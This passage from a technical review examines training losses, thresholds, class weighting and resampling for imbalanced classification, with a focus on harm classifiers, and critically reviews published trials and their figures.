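Giving little weight to confident mistakes hurts when the labels are right. A threat in unfamiliar slang may score 0.0001 because the network has never learned the slang, and soft J would leave the score there. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* reports a consistent result. After the switch from log loss to quadratic weighted kappa, the network gave the correct grade a probability near zero on just over 300 validation images, compared with just over 200 for log loss alone. To check whether the labels are right, a developer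 can read the hundred lowest-scoring messages labelled harmful. Soft J's weighting helps if most of them are harmless, but if most are real threats, training will do little to correct the failures that matter most.

### Keeping training out of the flat region

These results favour starting with log loss. Setting the output bias to log(π/(1 − π)), which is −4.6 at 1% prevalence, means the network doesn't have to learn the base rate first. Anyone using soft J from the first step would do better to start with outputs at 0.5, where its gradient is 25 times as large as at 0.01, and to lower the learning rate accordingly.

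Keeping some log loss throughout training is also sensible. At a constant score of 0.0001, adding soft J with a weight of 1 raises the pull on a harmful message only from 1.00 to 1.01, so nearly all of the pull out of collapse comes from log loss. Galdran, Dolz and colleagues escaped their two-grade solution by adding their cost term to a standard loss, which raised quadratic weighted kappa to 77.3%, from 75.8% with log loss alone.

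*On the Optimal Combination of Cross-Entropy and Soft Dice Losses* (Galdran, Carneiro and González Ballester, 2022) compared several ways of combining log loss with Dice loss, including adding them, shifting gradually from one to the other, and switching for the last 10% of training. A small network trained to outline foot ulcers reached an overlap of 77.9% with the sum, 77.5% with Dice alone and 74.9% with log loss alone. The training images all contained ulcers. On test data that included images without ulcers, the ranking reversed and log loss alone did best. A harm classifier trained on batches that always contain harmful messages could have a similar weakness on traffic with few or no harmful messages.

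Lux and colleagues changed the gradient, replacing p(1 − p) with the size of the error. With Dice, this raised the overlap on breast masses from 65% to 74% but lowered it on kidney tumours from 77% to 74%. Applied to soft J, the change produces ordinary log loss with class weights of 1/π and 1/(1 − π). Their full method also reduces the weight of predictions very close to 0 or 1. That setting needs care in a harm classifier because, at their exponent of 20, an example scored 0.001 keeps only 2% of its gradient, so the gradient fades again.

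Another option is to use the statistic only to decide when to stop training, which needs no gradient. Davari, Islam and colleagues (2021) did this with MCC in *On Mathews Correlation Coefficient and Improved Distance Map Loss*, while training on log loss to find glacier fronts in radar images. On one set of Antarctic glaciers, stopping on MCC instead of log loss raised the overlap between predicted and labelled fronts from 0.26 to 0.44. Much of the gain probably came from longer training, because validation log loss tended to end the runs too early.

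Whichever loss is in use, the developer should log the average score and the gradient size separately for each class. Under soft J, when every message scores 0.01, harmful and harmless messages each contribute 0.0099 to the gradient on the output bias, in opposite directions. When every message scores 0.0001, each class contributes about 0.0001. If both contributions shrink while J stays near zero, the gradient is fading. If they hold steady and J still doesn't move, merged features or a missing signal are more likely causes. Small gradients alone are weak evidence of collapse, because they also occur when soft J has succeeded in pushing scores to 0 and 1.

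If a network has collapsed to a constant score, that score can be raised by hand. Adding 2.3 to the output bias raises a score of 0.001 to 0.01 and increases the gradient of soft J on a harmful message from 0.10 to 0.99. This does not change J, which is zero at both scores. A period of training on log loss would have the same effect.

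## What trials of chance-corrected training found

Published trials give good evidence that a chance-corrected loss raises the statistic it is based on, but very little evidence that it prevents collapse. To show prevention, a trial needs an ordinary baseline that collapses. That baseline also needs a tuned threshold or class weights, because otherwise a higher J or κ may only mean that the new loss makes the network flag more examples.

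### Boosting on κ or J

AdaBoost, the standard boosting method, trains simple classifiers one after another. After each round, it raises the weight of the misclassified examples until they make up half the total weight, so the next classifier concentrates on them. A classifier with a weighted accuracy of a gets a vote with weight ln(a/(1 − a)), and training stops if a falls to 0.5 or below. In *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK*, Powers replaced a with (1 + κ)/2 or (1 + J)/2, where κ is kappa and J is informedness. Each of these exceeds 0.5 whenever the classifier beats chance.

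This change matters most when there are many classes. A one-level decision tree splits once on one feature, so it can predict only two classes. On 26 equally common letters, it is right at most 2 times in 26, or 7.7%, and ordinary AdaBoost stops immediately. The same tree can have a κ of 0.04, which gives a corrected accuracy of 0.52 and lets training continue.

Powers tested this on six datasets of written characters and speech sounds. The table gives J for a single one-level tree and for the boosted model after up to 260 rounds.

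| Dataset | Classes | Single tree | Boosted on accuracy | Boosted on κ | Boosted on J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| OptDigits | 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| PenDigits | 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Letter | 26 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Isolet | 26 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Vowel | 11 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Boosting on accuracy never improved on the single tree. Boosting on J clearly helped on four datasets, made almost no difference on Isolet and made results worse on Vowel. Powers describes corrected boosting as successful on all six datasets, but these figures don't support that.

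The classes in these datasets are roughly equal in size, so the trial concerns a stopping rule that is too strict when there are many classes, and has little bearing on rare classes. The SAMME method relaxes the rule more simply, by requiring only that accuracy exceed 1/K for K classes. Powers argues that 1/K is no longer the chance level once boosting has reweighted the examples, but did not include SAMME in the comparison.

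The advantage nearly disappeared with stronger classifiers. Full decision trees usually pass the 0.5 test anyway. Boosting them on J instead of accuracy raised J from 0.85 to 0.90 on Vowel, from 0.84 to 0.87 on Handwritten, and by 0.01 or less on the other four datasets. With Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, boosting of any kind helped only on Vowel, where ordinary boosting appeared to do best.

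Two thyroid datasets are closer to the harm problem because most of the patients in them are healthy. On "hypothyroid", a single one-level tree had a J of 0.96. Boosting on accuracy cut this to 0.38, while boosting on κ cut it to 0.89 and boosting on J cut it to 0.84. On "sick", boosting on accuracy lowered J from 0.86 to 0.77, and both corrected versions left it at 0.86. Chance correction therefore limited the damage from boosting, but did no better than the single tree on either dataset. With full trees, the corrected versions were slightly worse than boosting on accuracy on "hypothyroid" (0.97 against 0.99) and slightly better on "sick" (0.88 against 0.84). Powers attributes such setbacks to the trees, which were still trained on uncorrected accuracy.

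AdaBoost also compensates for a rare class on its own. Suppose 1% of messages in a stream are harmful and the first tree never flags anything. Its accuracy is 0.99, so AdaBoost gives its "harmless" vote a weight of 4.6, the log-odds of the base rate. AdaBoost then raises the weight of the missed messages to half the total, so the second tree trains on an effectively balanced stream. Chance correction would reject the first tree and save a round. Powers likewise notes that ordinary boosting may offset the imbalance by itself, but with needless iterations.

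### A reported collapse under log loss

Barbez, Khomh and Guéhéneuc (2019), in *A Machine-learning Based Ensemble Method For Anti-patterns Detection*, trained on MCC because training on log loss had collapsed. They wanted to find design faults in Java programs, such as the "God Class", a unit of code that does too much of a program's work, and "Feature Envy", where a function uses another unit's data more than its own. People had identified 73 God Classes among 4,240 units of code in eight programs, a prevalence of 1.7%.

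Their small networks took six or seven measurements used by existing detection tools, such as the number of functions in a unit. The loss was −MCC, computed from soft counts produced by a steepened sigmoid. They trained ten networks and averaged the networks' probabilities, testing on each program in turn after training on the other seven.

| | God Class precision | God Class recall | God Class MCC | Feature Envy MCC |
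|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing tool | 28% | 47% | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Decision tree that picks a tool for each case | 27% | 26% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Networks trained on MCC | 45% | 51% | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The networks found about 37 of the 73 God Classes with about 45 false alarms, while the best older tool found about 34 with about 88. The networks are useful detectors, but comparing them with older tools doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

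Barbez and colleagues write that log loss leads to "useless models that assign the majority label to all input instances". Their explanation, that log loss maximises expected accuracy, is wrong. They compared their training procedure with conventional ones in preliminary experiments but did not publish the results, though they acknowledge that such a comparison would be desirable. So there are no score histograms or precision-recall curves to show how the networks failed. The networks may have ranked the units well but scored them all below 0.5, in which case a lower threshold would have been enough.

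When tested on new programs, the networks trained on MCC found none of the 11 God Classes in one of the eight, where their MCC was −0.04. The researchers attributed this to overfitting.

### The largest comparison with log loss

Han and colleagues ran the broadest test of a chance-corrected loss, on 102 two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up 6% to 39% of the examples. They used two kinds of network, one with no hidden layer and one with a single hidden layer of two units. They trained each kind on log loss, squared error and their own balanced-accuracy loss, and compared the results by ten-fold cross-validation.

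The balanced-accuracy loss gave the highest balanced accuracy on 89 of the 102 datasets without a hidden layer and on 94 with one. The size of the gain over log loss depended on the imbalance:

| Share of the commoner class | Datasets | Gain with no hidden layer | Gain with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 70–80% | 19 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 80–90% | 37 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
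| Over 90% | 15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

These gains are in balanced accuracy, so the gains in J are twice as large, but many were still modest. When Han and colleagues counted differences of less than 0.05 as ties, a Bayesian test gave an 86% probability that the two losses were practically equivalent for models without a hidden layer, and a 91% probability for models with one.

A fixed threshold could produce the same pattern. J is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence, so a log-loss network with a threshold of 0.5 falls further below its best J as the rare class gets rarer. The comparison had no log-loss baseline with a tuned threshold or class weights. On four further datasets, it did test resampling the training data, which greatly narrowed the gap between log loss and J.

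The detailed scores on those four datasets make it possible to work out where the gain came from. One of them has 100,000 patient records, of which about one in twelve belongs to a person with diabetes. From the published accuracy, balanced accuracy and class ratio, the results without a hidden layer come to roughly the following:

| | Log loss | Balanced-accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes cases found, of 8,300 | 4,900 | 7,500 |
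| False alarms | 600 | 11,600 |
| J | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| κ | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The network trained on the balanced-accuracy loss found 2,600 more cases than the log-loss network but raised 11,000 more false alarms, about four for each extra case. Informedness (J) rose while κ and F1 fell, as they would if someone had lowered the log-loss network's threshold. Lowering the threshold might have worked just as well, or somewhat better or worse.

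Log loss was also far from collapse here. Similar arithmetic puts its recall at 59% on the diabetes data and between 46% and 86% on the other three datasets. The closest case to collapse was the network without a hidden layer trained with squared error on simulated data with 10% positives, where recall was only about 5%. Recall with log loss was about 46% on the same data, so switching to the usual loss removed most of the problem.

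Han and colleagues also compared their loss, which uses a steepened sigmoid, with the score-oriented loss, which uses a random threshold. In models without a hidden layer, the two losses gave balanced accuracies within 0.005 of each other on all four datasets. The choice between them seems to matter much less than the choice of statistic.

### Trials that never ran log loss

Guastavino and colleagues trained a video network on −J to forecast solar flares over the next 24 hours. They built training sets with the flare rates of the same phase of the solar cycle, so flares were about as common in training as they would be in use.

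In a test covering March to December 2015, strong flares (class M and above) followed 40 of 744 videos. The network forecast 30 of the 40 and raised 74 false alarms, giving a J of 0.64 and a κ of 0.37. It predicted a strong flare for 14% of the videos, 2.6 times the actual rate.

The results don't show whether a network trained on log loss would have collapsed on these data. The network trained on J clearly didn't collapse, but the researchers chose the epoch with the best score on a validation set, so they would have passed over any epoch in which it had collapsed.

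In the second test, which covered January to September 2017, strong flares followed only nine of 289 videos. Choosing the epoch by ordinary J gave six correct flare forecasts and a J of 0.60. Choosing it by a version of J that reduces the penalty for badly timed forecasts gave eight correct flare forecasts and an ordinary J of 0.80. Two flares account for nearly the whole difference. With nine positives, the standard error of recall is about 0.16, so this test is too small to judge a change of loss.

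Abhishek and Hamarneh compared their MCC loss with Dice loss for outlining skin lesions. The overlap between predicted and true outlines, measured by the Jaccard index, rose on all three of their datasets:

| Dataset | Test images | Overlap with Dice loss | Overlap with MCC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2017 | 600 | 0.676 | 0.752 |
| DermoFit | 390 | 0.742 | 0.778 |
| PH2 | 60 | 0.805 | 0.811 |

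On ISIC 2017, MCC loss raised recall from 0.75 to 0.81 without adding false positives, so it did more than shift the threshold. The network trained on MCC loss also had a higher Dice coefficient than the network trained on Dice loss (0.84 against 0.78), so the Dice network had evidently not reached the best Dice score it could. Abhishek and Hamarneh say this needs further investigation. Training may have been slower or less stable under Dice loss, or the run may have been unlucky, since they trained only one network per loss on each dataset. Their significance tests cover variation between images but not between training runs.

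The published accuracy, recall and specificity suggest that lesions filled roughly 30% of the pixels in ISIC 2017, and a model trained with Dice loss already found three-quarters of those pixels. The trial supports choosing MCC over Dice loss for this kind of image, but it is not evidence about whether log loss needs replacing at a prevalence of 1%.

### Weighted kappa for graded outcomes

*Extreme-value forest fire prediction* has one of the fairer baselines, because its cross-entropy networks already had a tuned correction for class imbalance. The study's networks predicted the daily fire risk in each French department on a five-level scale from no fire to extreme. Most days have no fire, so the researchers tried keeping between 15% and 100% of those days in the training data and chose the share that worked best on a validation set.

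Weighted kappa loss still did better than cross-entropy on the two most severe levels. On an overlap measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the average score across six network designs was 0.43 with weighted kappa and 0.33 with cross-entropy, and every design scored higher with weighted kappa. Over all days the difference was much smaller. For one recurrent network, overlap rose from 0.23 to 0.25, while recall for days with any fire rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

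Chance correction may not be responsible for most of this gain. The study also tested a generalised Dice loss that penalises distant mistakes more than near ones but doesn't correct for chance. This loss averaged 0.40, about two-thirds of the way from cross-entropy to weighted kappa. Like kappa, it gives a score of zero to a network that always predicts "no fire". A version of cross-entropy adapted to ordered levels averaged only 0.34, so using the order of the levels was not enough by itself.

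The improvement on severe days also came largely from moving predictions to intermediate levels, which raises the overlap score. None of the losses produced a model that reliably predicted the top two levels. The test set had only 12 days at the most extreme level.

In *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification*, Beckham and Pal trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from 35,126 photographs, of which 73% showed no disease and 2% showed the most severe grade. They turned each network's probabilities into a grade by rounding the average grade. This rule suits quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors most, because it tends to give intermediate grades when the network is unsure. The log-loss baseline therefore had the equivalent of a suitable threshold for grades, which few of the other trials provided.

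Training directly on quadratic weighted kappa still gave a higher kappa on the validation set than training on log loss. This is better evidence than most that a kappa loss can improve more than the final decision threshold. But ordinary squared error, which has no chance correction, did better still when the network could learn a numerical value for each grade and its output was limited to the range of the scale. For graded harm, squared error is therefore a better first choice than weighted kappa, since it is simpler and works with any batch size.

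### Which trials are about collapse

| Trial | Trained on | Baseline | Evidence that the baseline collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* | κ or J | Boosting on accuracy | Stopped early on many-class data |
| Barbez and colleagues | MCC | Older tools | Stated for log loss, without figures |
| Han and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | Log loss, threshold not tuned | None; recall of 46–86% on four datasets |
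| Guastavino and colleagues | J | None | Not tested |
| Abhishek and Hamarneh | MCC | Dice loss | None; recall of 75% on the largest dataset |
| *Extreme-value forest fire prediction* | Weighted κ | Cross-entropy, tuned undersampling | None; recall of 52–61% for any fire |
| *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* | Weighted κ | Log loss, suitable decision rule | None reported |

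Only Barbez and colleagues describe a network that gave every input the majority label under log loss, and they published no measurements of it. Powers's boosting on accuracy failed for a different reason. Its stopping rule required an accuracy that a one-level tree could not reach. The other trials concern higher scores, usually on the statistic used in training or a similar one.

### How far the results apply to language models

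None of these trials trained a harm classifier or fine-tuned a language model. The finding most likely to carry over is that a loss built on J makes a classifier flag more items than a loss built on κ, or log loss with a cutoff of 0.5, because this follows from the definitions of the statistics, whatever the model. The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over.

One reason is that most of the networks compared with log loss were tiny, and the choice of loss affects ranking most in models with little capacity. A language model begins fine-tuning with features learned from large amounts of text, so the threshold probably matters more than the loss. Han and colleagues' one experiment with a large network fits this expectation. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, to pick out one handwritten digit from the other nine, and balanced accuracy was 0.97 with log loss and 0.98 with their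 own loss. But the task was so easy that neither loss could have done much better.

Batch size is another difference. On the 102 datasets, the hidden-layer networks trained on balanced accuracy used half of the training data in each batch, while those trained on log loss used a twentieth. For a stream of 100,000 messages, half would be 50,000, far more than a developer can normally fit in memory with a language model. The batches that fit will often contain no harmful messages, which is a problem mainly for κ and MCC.

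The trials also typically trained for 100 epochs or more, whereas developers often fine-tune a language model for only a few. A run that short may end during a temporary collapse. If the model's scores start well above the base rate, a chance-corrected loss could then appear to prevent collapse when it only speeds up early learning.

Forecasters also have clearer labels, since a solar flare either happens or doesn't. Deciding whether a message is harmful takes judgment, as do some medical diagnoses. *Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured how well models agreed with several medical experts, on a scale where 1 means a model does as well as the average expert. Networks trained with class-balanced log loss on the experts' majority vote scored 1.04 for judging the movements of people with chronic pain, but only 0.76 for spotting abnormalities in bone X-rays. Balancing the classes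 did not bring the X-ray networks up to the level of the average expert, and a harm classifier trained on disputed labels could fall short in the same way. People who send harmful messages may also reword them to avoid detection, a problem that forecasters of fires and flares don't face.

A developer could settle the question for a particular harm classifier with a fairly small experiment. The developer would fine-tune the same language model on the same data stream with plain log loss, class-weighted log loss, and log loss plus 1 − J, using several random seeds for each. They would choose every threshold on validation data, then compare J and the area under the precision-recall curve on the test set. If the areas are similar, the J term has only moved the decision threshold. If the areas stay near 0.01 with both plain and class-weighted log loss, even after longer training, and rise well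 above it with the J term, the new loss has prevented collapse.

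## Thresholds, class weights and resampling as alternatives

The main objection to chance-corrected losses is that they are unnecessary. Log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, and each of the statistics compared earlier is highest at some threshold on those probabilities. A developer could therefore train on log loss, lower the threshold from 0.5 to the one that maximizes the chosen statistic, and reach the same decisions.

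### When moving the threshold is enough

The argument doesn't require perfect probabilities. If the developer sets the threshold by a formula, such as π for J, the probabilities have to be accurate only near that threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the classifier flags a message whose true probability of harm is 0.30 whether it predicts 0.30 or 0.90. If the developer instead tries many thresholds on validation data and keeps the best, the probabilities can be wrong everywhere as long as the ranking near the threshold is right.

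Informedness (J) requires a classifier to distinguish between lower probabilities of harm than κ does. At 1% prevalence, its threshold separates messages with a 2% chance of harm from those with a 0.5% chance. Among 2,000 similar messages, about 40 would be harmful at the higher rate and 10 at the lower, a difference that is hard to learn from 1,000 harmful examples in total.

Some direct evidence supports the formula. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tests TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies rows of a table after reading labelled examples. On one dataset, with 500 labelled examples, balanced accuracy peaked when the threshold was close to the rare class's share, whether that share was 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

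Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, ran a broader test on 45 two-class tasks with imbalances from 1.5 to 1 up to 178 to 1, though 30 of the tasks used synthetic data. Choosing the threshold on validation data, instead of leaving it at 0.5, raised F1 by 0.059 on average. It helped in 138 of 180 combinations of task and model, and hurt in 31.

Musayev also tried SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. The average gain from SMOTE with a tuned threshold was larger, at 0.076, but the breakdown by model is more informative:

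| Model | F1 gain from tuning the threshold | F1 gain from SMOTE and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

For the first three models, tuning the threshold alone worked better. Adding class weights didn't help them either, since the average gain was 0.055 with weights and 0.067 without. For the neural network, however, tuning the threshold alone achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. One possible reason is that the network used early stopping, which the scikit-learn library bases on accuracy by default. Accuracy barely changes while a network still gives every input the common label, so training may have ended before the network learned the rare class.

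Musayev found almost no correlation (−0.09) between calibration error and the benefit of tuning the threshold, so calibration error is a poor guide to which classifiers need a new threshold. For instance, the network that found the suspicious group is perfectly calibrated but still needs a lower threshold. Trying a range of thresholds takes seconds, so there is little reason to predict the benefit in advance.

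### When a new threshold can't help

A threshold can't repair a bad ranking, as Musayev's results on a well-known set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, show. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had an F1 of 0.59 at the default threshold and about 0.65 at a tuned one. With SMOTE and a tuned threshold, its F1 reached 0.84, and the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 0.53 to 0.79. A random forest on the same data had an F1 of 0.86 at the default threshold, and neither SMOTE nor threshold tuning improved it. The bad ranking was therefore specific to one way of training, and it was visible in the low precision-recall area.

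Such failures are more likely when features are merged, because no threshold can separate them. They are also more likely when a model has limited capacity, which can force it to worsen one part of the ranking to improve another, as in the straight-line classifiers of Mao and colleagues.

The third condition is a shortage of rare examples, which affects the threshold as well as the ranking. In Musayev's tasks, the gain from tuning peaked at 0.120 for imbalances between 15 and 40 to 1, and fell to 0.045 beyond 100 to 1. Musayev suggests that the validation sets had too few positives to find the best threshold. With ten harmful messages in a validation set, one message on the wrong side of the threshold changes recall by 0.10. A threshold calculated from a formula avoids this noise, but only if the probabilities are calibrated.

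### Class weights and the log-odds shift

Class weighting multiplies the log loss of each harmful message by w₁ and that of each harmless one by w₀. Suppose a share p of a group of similar messages is harmful, and the model gives each of them a probability s. The average loss is

−w₁ p log s − w₀ (1 − p) log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s/(1 − s) = (w₁/w₀) × p/(1 − p)

So weighting multiplies the odds of harm by w₁/w₀, which adds ln(w₁/w₀) to the logit. The most common choice gives both classes the same total weight. This requires πw₁ = (1 − π)w₀, so the ratio is (1 − π)/π and the shift is

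ln((1 − π)/π)

At 1% prevalence, the ratio is 99 and the shift is 4.6. The weighted model outputs 0.5 when p/(1 − p) equals 1/99, or p equals 0.01, so its default threshold of 0.5 maximises J. In the running example, weighting raises the model's output from 0.30 to 0.98 for the suspicious group and from 0.004 to 0.29 for the remaining messages, so the default threshold now flags exactly the suspicious group.

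Any other threshold works the same way. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms can set w₁/w₀ to 20 and leave the threshold at 0.5. If the model can fit the true probabilities, this gives the same decisions as unweighted log loss with a threshold of 1/21.

Weighted log loss targets the same cut as soft J but has a much stronger gradient when scores are low. With weights of 1/π and 1/(1 − π), the gradient for a harmful message that scores 0.0001 is 100, compared with 0.01 under soft J. Weighted log loss also moves a constant score back toward 0.5, which soft J doesn't do. A developer who wants J's cut therefore has good reason to try class weights first.

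Soft J keeps its advantage over weighted log loss when many labels are wrong, because log loss already gives a large penalty when a harmless message is labelled harmful, and weighting makes that penalty about 100 times larger. Weighting also changes how a collapsed model appears in the training logs. The best constant answer becomes 0.5, and its average loss (with the weights scaled to average 1) is 0.693 instead of 0.056.

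### Oversampling and undersampling

Resampling changes the training mix without changing the loss function. Oversampling repeats harmful messages, and undersampling discards harmless ones. Both shift the logits just as class weights do. Including each harmful message 99 times, or keeping one in every 99 harmless messages, shifts them by 4.6.

Undersampling leaves 2,000 messages from the running example, which makes training fast but discards 98,000 harmless messages that could have taught the model what not to flag. Oversampling keeps every message, but three passes through the data repeat each harmful one about 300 times, so the model may memorise them. It is often reasonable to resample only part of the way to an even balance and choose the threshold afterwards.

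Combining remedies can overcorrect for class imbalance. If a developer balances the data by resampling and also applies weights computed from the original class sizes, the two shifts in log-odds add up to 9.2. A threshold of 0.5 on the model's output then flags any message whose actual probability of harm is above 0.0001. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a milder overcorrection on 100 classes of photos. Adding class-balanced sampling to logit adjustment, another correction for imbalance, raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

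### Focal loss and logit adjustment

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. If h is the probability that the model gives to the true label, the loss is

−(1 − h)^γ × log h

With γ at 2, a common setting, the log loss is multiplied by 0.0001 for an example with an h of 0.99 and by 0.25 for one with an h of 0.5. This is meant to keep thousands of easy harmless messages from outweighing the few difficult ones in the total loss.

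Without class weights, however, focal loss doesn't change which messages a well-fitted model flags at 0.5. The loss treats the two classes symmetrically, so the best output is above 0.5 only when the true probability is. Minimising it numerically with γ at 2 moves the suspicious group from 0.30 to 0.42 and the rest from 0.004 to 0.12. Both are still below 0.5, so the classifier flags nothing. The formula for J's cut no longer applies to these outputs, because a message with a true probability of 0.01 now scores 0.15. Focal loss may help a network learn a better ranking, but the developer still has to choose a threshold on validation data.

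Logit adjustment applies the log-odds shift directly. In the simplest version, the developer trains on ordinary log loss and then subtracts the log of each class's share from that class's logit. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to show that this correction minimises the average error rate over classes. With two classes, the correction adds 4.6 to the logit of harm, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.01.

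A second form builds the adjustment into training. The loss uses the logit minus 4.6, and the finished classifier uses the logit without the subtraction. In a two-class network with an output bias, this is also equivalent to moving the threshold. The bias absorbs the constant, so if weight decay doesn't act on the bias, the network trains exactly as it would on plain log loss with its bias started 4.6 lower, and it ranks examples the same way.

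Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data*, studied a loss function with three settings: a class weight, an additive adjustment to the logits and a multiplicative scaling of them. They trained 512 networks, each with a different combination of settings, to tell cats from dogs at a ratio of 100 to 1. The additive setting largely determined recall at a threshold of 0.5, with an R² of 0.92. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, but all three settings together explained only 30% of its variation.

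A smooth effect of the settings therefore doesn't explain most of the differences in ranking, which probably came from randomness in training. The standard deviation of the area across the 512 networks was 0.03, so someone who tries a new loss once and sees the area rise by that much has learned very little. To address this, Lieberman and colleagues trained one network over a range of settings, which improved the average result and made it less variable.

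### Six strategies on five harm classifiers

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (October 2026) applied most of these methods to harm classification. They collected answers from seven open-weight language models to about 6,000 prompts. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled an answer harmful if it complied with a malicious request. Of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful.

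The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers. Two were small text encoders that detect attacks in prompts, and a third, LAYA, combined an encoder with a small decision head. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, were language models that generate their verdicts as text, with 8 and 7 billion parameters respectively. For each classifier, they compared plain log loss, weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling raised the share of harmful examples to 20%. By the odds formula, a threshold of 0.5 on that mix corresponds to one of about 0.13 on the original data.

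They chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to break ties within 0.02, and then chose the threshold with the highest validation F1. The winners scored as follows on 6,998 test pairs:

| Classifier | Winning strategy | Precision-recall area | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.807 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Plain log loss | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 | 0.695 |
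| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 | 0.654 |

No strategy was best for all five classifiers. Undersampling and weighted oversampling were never best, while plain log loss was best for one classifier, although Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning "does not work well under this imbalance". They don't report scores for the strategies that weren't best, so it is unknown how much worse plain log loss was on the other four.

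The selection rule also limits what we can learn from the winning strategies. Selecting on recall alone rewards flagging more messages, so if the researchers measured recall at a cutoff of 0.5, the rule favoured strategies that raise the scores of all messages. The validation set had only about 190 harmful pairs, which gives a recall of 0.75 a standard error of 0.03, so some of the five choices may have been due to chance.

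Llama Guard's result is still strong. Based on the published rates, it caught about 218 of 249 harmful pairs with about 73 false alarms, giving a J of 0.87 and a κ of 0.80. It did this with weighted log loss and a tuned threshold. A chance-corrected loss might have done even better, but Mishra and colleagues didn't include one.

The input affected performance more than any visible difference between strategies. When the researchers withheld the response at test time, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.885 to 0.052, close to the chance level of 0.036. The comparison is a little unfair because they had trained it with the responses, and the other four still reached between 0.38 and 0.51 from prompts alone. But a developer who sees an area near chance should check what input the classifier receives before trying another way of weighting the loss.

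### Natural or balanced data

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether balancing is needed. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan, of which 7.18% were unsafe, and compared it with a version trained on 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe. The sizes imply that both sets had about 1,168 unsafe prompts, so the study compared the natural mix with undersampling.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Precision-recall area |
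|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 7.18% unsafe | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.002 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Balanced, 50% unsafe | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.962 | 0.950 |

The natural mix gave better precision and the balanced mix gave better recall, as expected from the log-odds shift. The natural version also had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve, which a shift can't explain. This may be because it was trained on about 13,900 more safe prompts.

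The differences are small in absolute terms. On a test set of 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe, the balanced version caught about three more unsafe prompts and raised about five false alarms instead of one. The differences would matter more on live traffic, because at the natural rate of 7.18% unsafe prompts, the same recall and false positive rates would give a precision of about 0.97 for the natural version and 0.89 for the balanced one. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only one and five false alarms.

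Training on the natural mix didn't cause collapse. After about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, with 13 safe prompts for every unsafe one, the classifier caught 94% of unsafe prompts without a special loss or a tuned threshold. However, the starting model could already detect harm, and a 7% share of unsafe prompts is much easier to handle than 1%.

Many developers of harm classifiers balance their data from the start. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, aimed for 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline examples in a set of 811,897. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier trained on about 54 million examples. Its developers duplicate each positive example, with reworded instructions, to offset a surplus of negatives. They then use plain cross-entropy and a threshold of 0.5. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, trained a small classification layer on top of a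 frozen language model, using a nearly balanced set of about 11,000 examples.

Balancing the training data keeps a classifier from scoring well by never flagging anything, but it also sets an operating point that the operator may not want. With DT-Guard's ratio of unsafe to safe examples, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of harm of only 0.014 on a stream where 1% of messages are harmful. That is close to the threshold that maximizes J and far below the one that maximizes κ. An operator who uses such a classifier on live traffic should expect many false alarms, and should raise the threshold if the classifier provides a score.

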